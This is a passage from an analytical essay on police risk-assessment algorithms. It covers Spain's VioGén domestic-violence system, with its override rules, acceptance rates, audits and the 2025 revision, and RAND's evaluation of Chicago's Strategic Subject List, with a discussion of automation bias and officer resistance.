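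| Level | Examples of police duties | Deadline for the next reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Give the woman a 24-hour contact number and safety advice, and keep in touch with her | 60 days with court measures in force, 90 without |
| Medium | Interview her in person, and make occasional checks at her home, her workplace and her children's school | 30 days |
| High | Make frequent random checks on the man's movements, and ask prosecutors to have him tracked electronically | 7 days |
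| Extreme | Guard her in person at all times and monitor the man intensively, until he is no longer an imminent threat | 72 hours |

These deadlines apply after a first reassessment, which normally follows the first court hearing and comes no more than 15 days after the original form. In special relevance cases at medium or high risk, police must wait at least seven days before that reassessment, because the ministry wants to stop the level from dropping sharply during a dangerous period.

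The duties are compulsory even when the officer handling the case lacks the staff to carry them out. In that case, the officer must record the problem in VioGén and alert someone who can assign more people.

### Officers can raise a level but not lower it

An officer may raise the level the system calculates if the woman seems to need more protection for a reason the questionnaire does not cover, but may not lower it. An officer who thinks the formula gives too little weight to a threat already recorded on the form therefore has no clear ground for an override. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues describe the rule that officers can only raise the level in an academic poster on the previous version, so it predates the 2025 protocol.

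A level can still fall, since the system recalculates it at every reassessment. An override therefore seems to last only until the next reassessment. An officer who raises a case from medium to high must normally reassess it within a week and then decide again whether to raise it.

Officers have more freedom to reduce protection when they close a case. They can stop monitoring a low-risk case if no court measures are in force and they judge that the conditions for another assault no longer exist. They must first contact the woman and reassess the risk. If the case was at medium risk or above at any point in the previous three months, they must also supervise it for at least three more months. An override rate would not count these closures, although closing a case by mistake could expose a woman to more danger than assigning the wrong risk level.

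The one-way rule protects women from officers who underestimate the danger, but it can be unfair to the men those women report. An officer who thinks the level is too high can add comments but can't lower it. The level goes to the court, and Martinez and colleagues point out that judges can use it when deciding on a protection order or pretrial detention.

### What the 95% figure shows

Accounts of VioGén often report that officers keep the calculated risk level 95% of the time. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes this figure from a 2014 publication by Zurita Bayona, and the ministry has since issued new rules in 2016, 2019 and 2025. There seems to be no published rate for the current version, and no breakdown of how often officers raise or lower the level. If the rule that officers can only raise the level already applied in 2014, the other 5% were all increases.

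Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, infers that officers are handing the decision over to the system. In one passage it also says that 95% of officers left the score unchanged, but the figure is a share of assessments, so most officers may have overridden the system at some point.

An acceptance rate of 95% doesn't prove that officers rely on VioGén too much, though they may well do so. The rate counts some disagreements as acceptance, because officers can raise a risk level but can't lower it. Suppose an officer makes 100 assessments and thinks that 80 of the levels are right, 5 are too low and 15 are too high. The officer raises the 5 and has to leave the 15 alone. The acceptance rate is 95%, although the officer agreed with the system only 80% of the time.

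The officer also answers the questions that determine the risk level. An officer who believes a woman is in serious danger may answer "yes" to a question when unsure, and the level may then match the officer's opinion without an override. Some of Virginia's pretrial officers influenced recommendations in a similar way.

Workload could have the opposite effect and stop officers from raising a level they believe is too low. Keeping a case at high risk instead of medium increases reassessments from about 12 a year to 52 and adds frequent checks on the man. Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question the system less when they are busier. An officer who notices a mistake but has no time to act on it is not showing automation bias, although the woman gets too little protection either way.

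The ministry could get better evidence of automation bias by asking some officers to write down the risk level they would assign before the system shows its own. It could then check how often officers who had written "high" accepted the system's "low" without learning anything new.

### Women killed after a low rating

In 2022 a police officer in Madrid answered VioGén's 35 questions about Lobna Hemid, and the system rated her case low-risk. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the police accepted the rating and that she went home without further protection. Her husband spent one night in custody, and seven weeks later he killed her and then himself.

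There have been other such cases. Australia's ABC News reports that 274 women in the system have been killed, and that dozens of them had been rated low or no risk. The 274 are roughly one in 3,000 of the women whose cases police have entered since 2007.

VioGén can rank cases well even if many of the women killed had low ratings. Suppose police rate 80,000 women as low-risk, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed, and 10,000 as higher-risk, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. We would expect eight deaths in the low-risk group and ten in the other. The system has separated the groups very well, yet almost half of the deaths are in the group that gets the least protection.

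The deaths do show that officers should not take a low rating to mean a woman is safe. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes figures from the same investigation, in which about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. The system ranked these two groups in the right order, but 14% is a high rate for a group rated low risk. The true rates are probably higher, because some women do not go back to the police.

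It is harder to say what went wrong in a single case. The officer may have lacked information that the woman was afraid to give, or the formula may have given too little weight to something on the form. The error would be automation bias only if the officer knew of a danger but trusted the rating instead.

In September 2020, Spain's Audiencia Nacional, a national court, ordered the Interior Ministry to pay compensation for an error in assessing risk, according to Estévez Mendoza's *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*.

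### The Eticas audit and the 2025 version

Eticas first contacted the ministry in 2018 and got a meeting only with the help of a member of Congress. It offered to audit VioGén confidentially and for free, but nothing came of the offer. In 2021 it began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which works with survivors of domestic violence. Without access to the formula or the case data, the auditors relied on published sources and on the experiences of women, lawyers and support organisations.

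Of the women Eticas interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén and only 35% knew their risk level. Women who contact a survivors' organisation may have had worse experiences than most, so these percentages may not apply to everyone in the system. The auditors also found that most research on VioGén came from people who had helped to develop it or who had ties to the ministry or the police. This is a good reason to let outsiders check the research, though it doesn't make the research wrong.

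Spanish law provides for audits of fully automated decisions by public bodies. This rule does not cover VioGén because an officer makes the decision. Eticas argues that the law should also require independent audits of highly automated systems like VioGén. The argument holds without proof of automation bias, since a formula that determines most protection decisions deserves scrutiny even if officers have good reasons to follow it.

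In its 2025 protocol, the ministry states that the officer makes the final decision, "ya sea en acuerdo o desacuerdo" (whether agreeing or disagreeing) with the system. But an officer who disagrees with the risk level can only raise it, not lower it. López Ossorio told ABC News that VioGén needs continual improvement, but that other institutions must also improve because risk changes over time.

The new version took effect on 30 June 2025. Its most visible change was to remove "no apreciado", the lowest of the five levels listed in the Ministerio de Igualdad's *Atención policial*. This level meant that the system had detected no particular risk, and Eticas had reported that 45% of cases were at this level. The Ministerio del Interior explains that the name was inaccurate because some of these cases led to serious assaults. Its *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025) lists only the four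 remaining levels.

Renaming a VioGén risk level may affect how officers behave, because "no risk detected" gives them more reason to stop looking than "low" does. It can't make the system better at identifying which women are in danger.

Officers must also tell each woman her risk level and the main factors behind it, and record that they have done so. She could then point out mistakes that an officer would miss, since she may be the only person who knows that an answer on the form is wrong. People whom the UK's IPIC software selects usually have no such chance to correct mistakes.

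### Chicago's list

The model behind the first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List counted each person's links to homicide victims through arrests in the previous five years, giving more weight to recent links. Someone had a first-degree link if police had arrested them together with a person who later became a homicide victim, and a second-degree link if the connection ran through one other person. The model estimated only the risk of being killed, although the police also wanted to find likely shooters.

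*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) is the research organisation RAND's evaluation of the pilot. The police planned to list the 20 highest-scoring people in each district, plus anyone else with the maximum score. A central unit reviewed the names, using police intelligence as well as the scores, and the final list of 426 people went out in March 2013.

District commanders were responsible for acting on the list, but headquarters did not tell them which measures to use for which people and mainly pointed them to the department's existing gang strategies. The researchers interviewed commanders or their deputies 43 times across all 22 districts and found that most had settled on some form of contact with listed people. In seven districts, commanders assigned officers to seek them out, often at home. In ten, officers were to approach listed people they happened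 to notice, and five districts did some of both. One district also delivered warning letters together with a non-profit organisation that could arrange services.

Senior officers paid little attention to the list. Saunders and colleagues observed 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answer for crime in their areas. Nobody mentioned the list in 33 of them, and in six it was mentioned but not discussed. In the other nine, senior officers gave some guidance, such as to find ways to detain listed people for longer instead of arresting them for minor offences. The researchers saw no sign that anyone followed up.

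The list also did not separate people who might shoot someone from people who might be shot. An officer would presumably want to investigate the first group and protect the second. The researchers suggest that commanders may have hesitated to intervene without clearer orders because the model had identified the people on the list as potential victims.

### What RAND measured

The police department would not choose at random who went on the list, so Saunders and colleagues built a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who had been arrested before, had at least one link to a homicide victim, and were not on the list. Some of these people scored as high as people on the list but were missing from it, partly because the central unit had left them off. The researchers gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, arrest record and links to victims. After weighting,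 the comparison group was statistically equivalent to about 273 people.

The table compares the two groups over the following year. A figure of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Likelihood for listed people relative to the comparison group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |
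| Arrest for any offence | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| Police recorded a contact | 1.48 | 0.007 |

The evaluation found no significant fall in victimization, but it could have missed a large one. For shootings, the margin of error runs from a 63% reduction in the odds to a 75% increase. City-wide homicides fell by about four a month after the list came out. However, the researchers found similar falls when they pretended that the list had started several months earlier, so the list probably did not cause the drop.

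The rise in arrests for shootings is statistically significant but is based on very few people. Police arrested nine people from the list and five from the matched group for shootings. If the matched group had an effective size of 273 people, the raw rates were 2.1% and 1.8%, and most of the estimated rise comes from the researchers' adjustments for other characteristics.

Police told the researchers that they used the list to look for suspects after a shooting. This would explain why arrests for shootings rose while arrests overall did not clearly rise. It also fits the finding that the extra contact with officers did not account for the additional shooting arrests. But the central unit used its own intelligence to choose whom to list. If it picked people police already considered violent, those people might have been arrested for shootings more often even without the list.

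The researchers doubt that the list provoked more shootings, although they can't rule it out. They checked whether the shootings happened before or after the list came out, but the police had recorded a date for only five of the nine arrests.

Even a perfect response to the list could not have reduced Chicago's homicides by much, because only three of the 405 people killed in the following year were on it. Later versions of the model apparently predicted better and showed officers each person's risk factors. According to the developers, 29% of the 400 people with the highest scores were involved in gun violence within 18 months. Chicago eventually ended the list, but RAND's evaluation covers only the first version, so it can't explain that decision.

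### How officers resist predictive tools

Chicago's commanders may have neglected the list because they were busy, or because nobody had told them what to do with it. Officers elsewhere have resisted predictive tools more deliberately. *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, by Brayne and Christin, draws on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a criminal court. Managers in both presented algorithms as more objective and efficient than human judgement, but staff feared that the tools would devalue their skills and help managers watch them.

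Brayne and Christin describe two forms of resistance that would not show up in an override rate. One is foot-dragging, in which staff ignore a tool or use it as little as they can without openly refusing. The other is obscuring data so that managers or the software get a less complete picture of their work.

The fieldwork shows how staff resist but doesn't measure how many do. It also suggests that a predictive tool may move discretion somewhere harder to see rather than remove it. This could happen with VioGén, because officers who can't lower a risk level still decide how to answer ambiguous questions. Police supervisors could check for it by having a second officer complete some of the forms from the same evidence.

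### After the score appears

A Spanish officer who sees a "high" risk rating has to arrange specific protection and reassess the case within days. Doing nothing would break the protocol, and the missing entries in VioGén could reveal it. In Chicago, a commander could do very little about a listed person and still not depart from any instruction. Commanders had even less instruction than Boston's restaurant inspectors, who were at least expected to visit the places on their list. Nobody could therefore have calculated an override rate for Chicago's list.

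Fixed duties also limit what police can use a score for. VioGén's levels mostly determine how police protect a woman who has reported violence, although at the higher levels they also surveil a man who may not have been convicted. In Chicago, police could use the same list to offer someone help, send an officer to visit them or treat them as a suspect in a shooting. Saunders and colleagues point out that wrongly listing someone matters little if the police response is harmless, but can do serious damage if the response is invasive.

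Making duties compulsory helps only if the duties prevent violence. The New York Times investigation credits VioGén with reducing repeat attacks overall, but the fall could be due to the risk levels, the protection or something else. RAND could not tell whether Chicago's pilot failed because the idea was wrong or because so few districts did anything beyond contacting people on the list. Clear instructions would have made that easier to find out.
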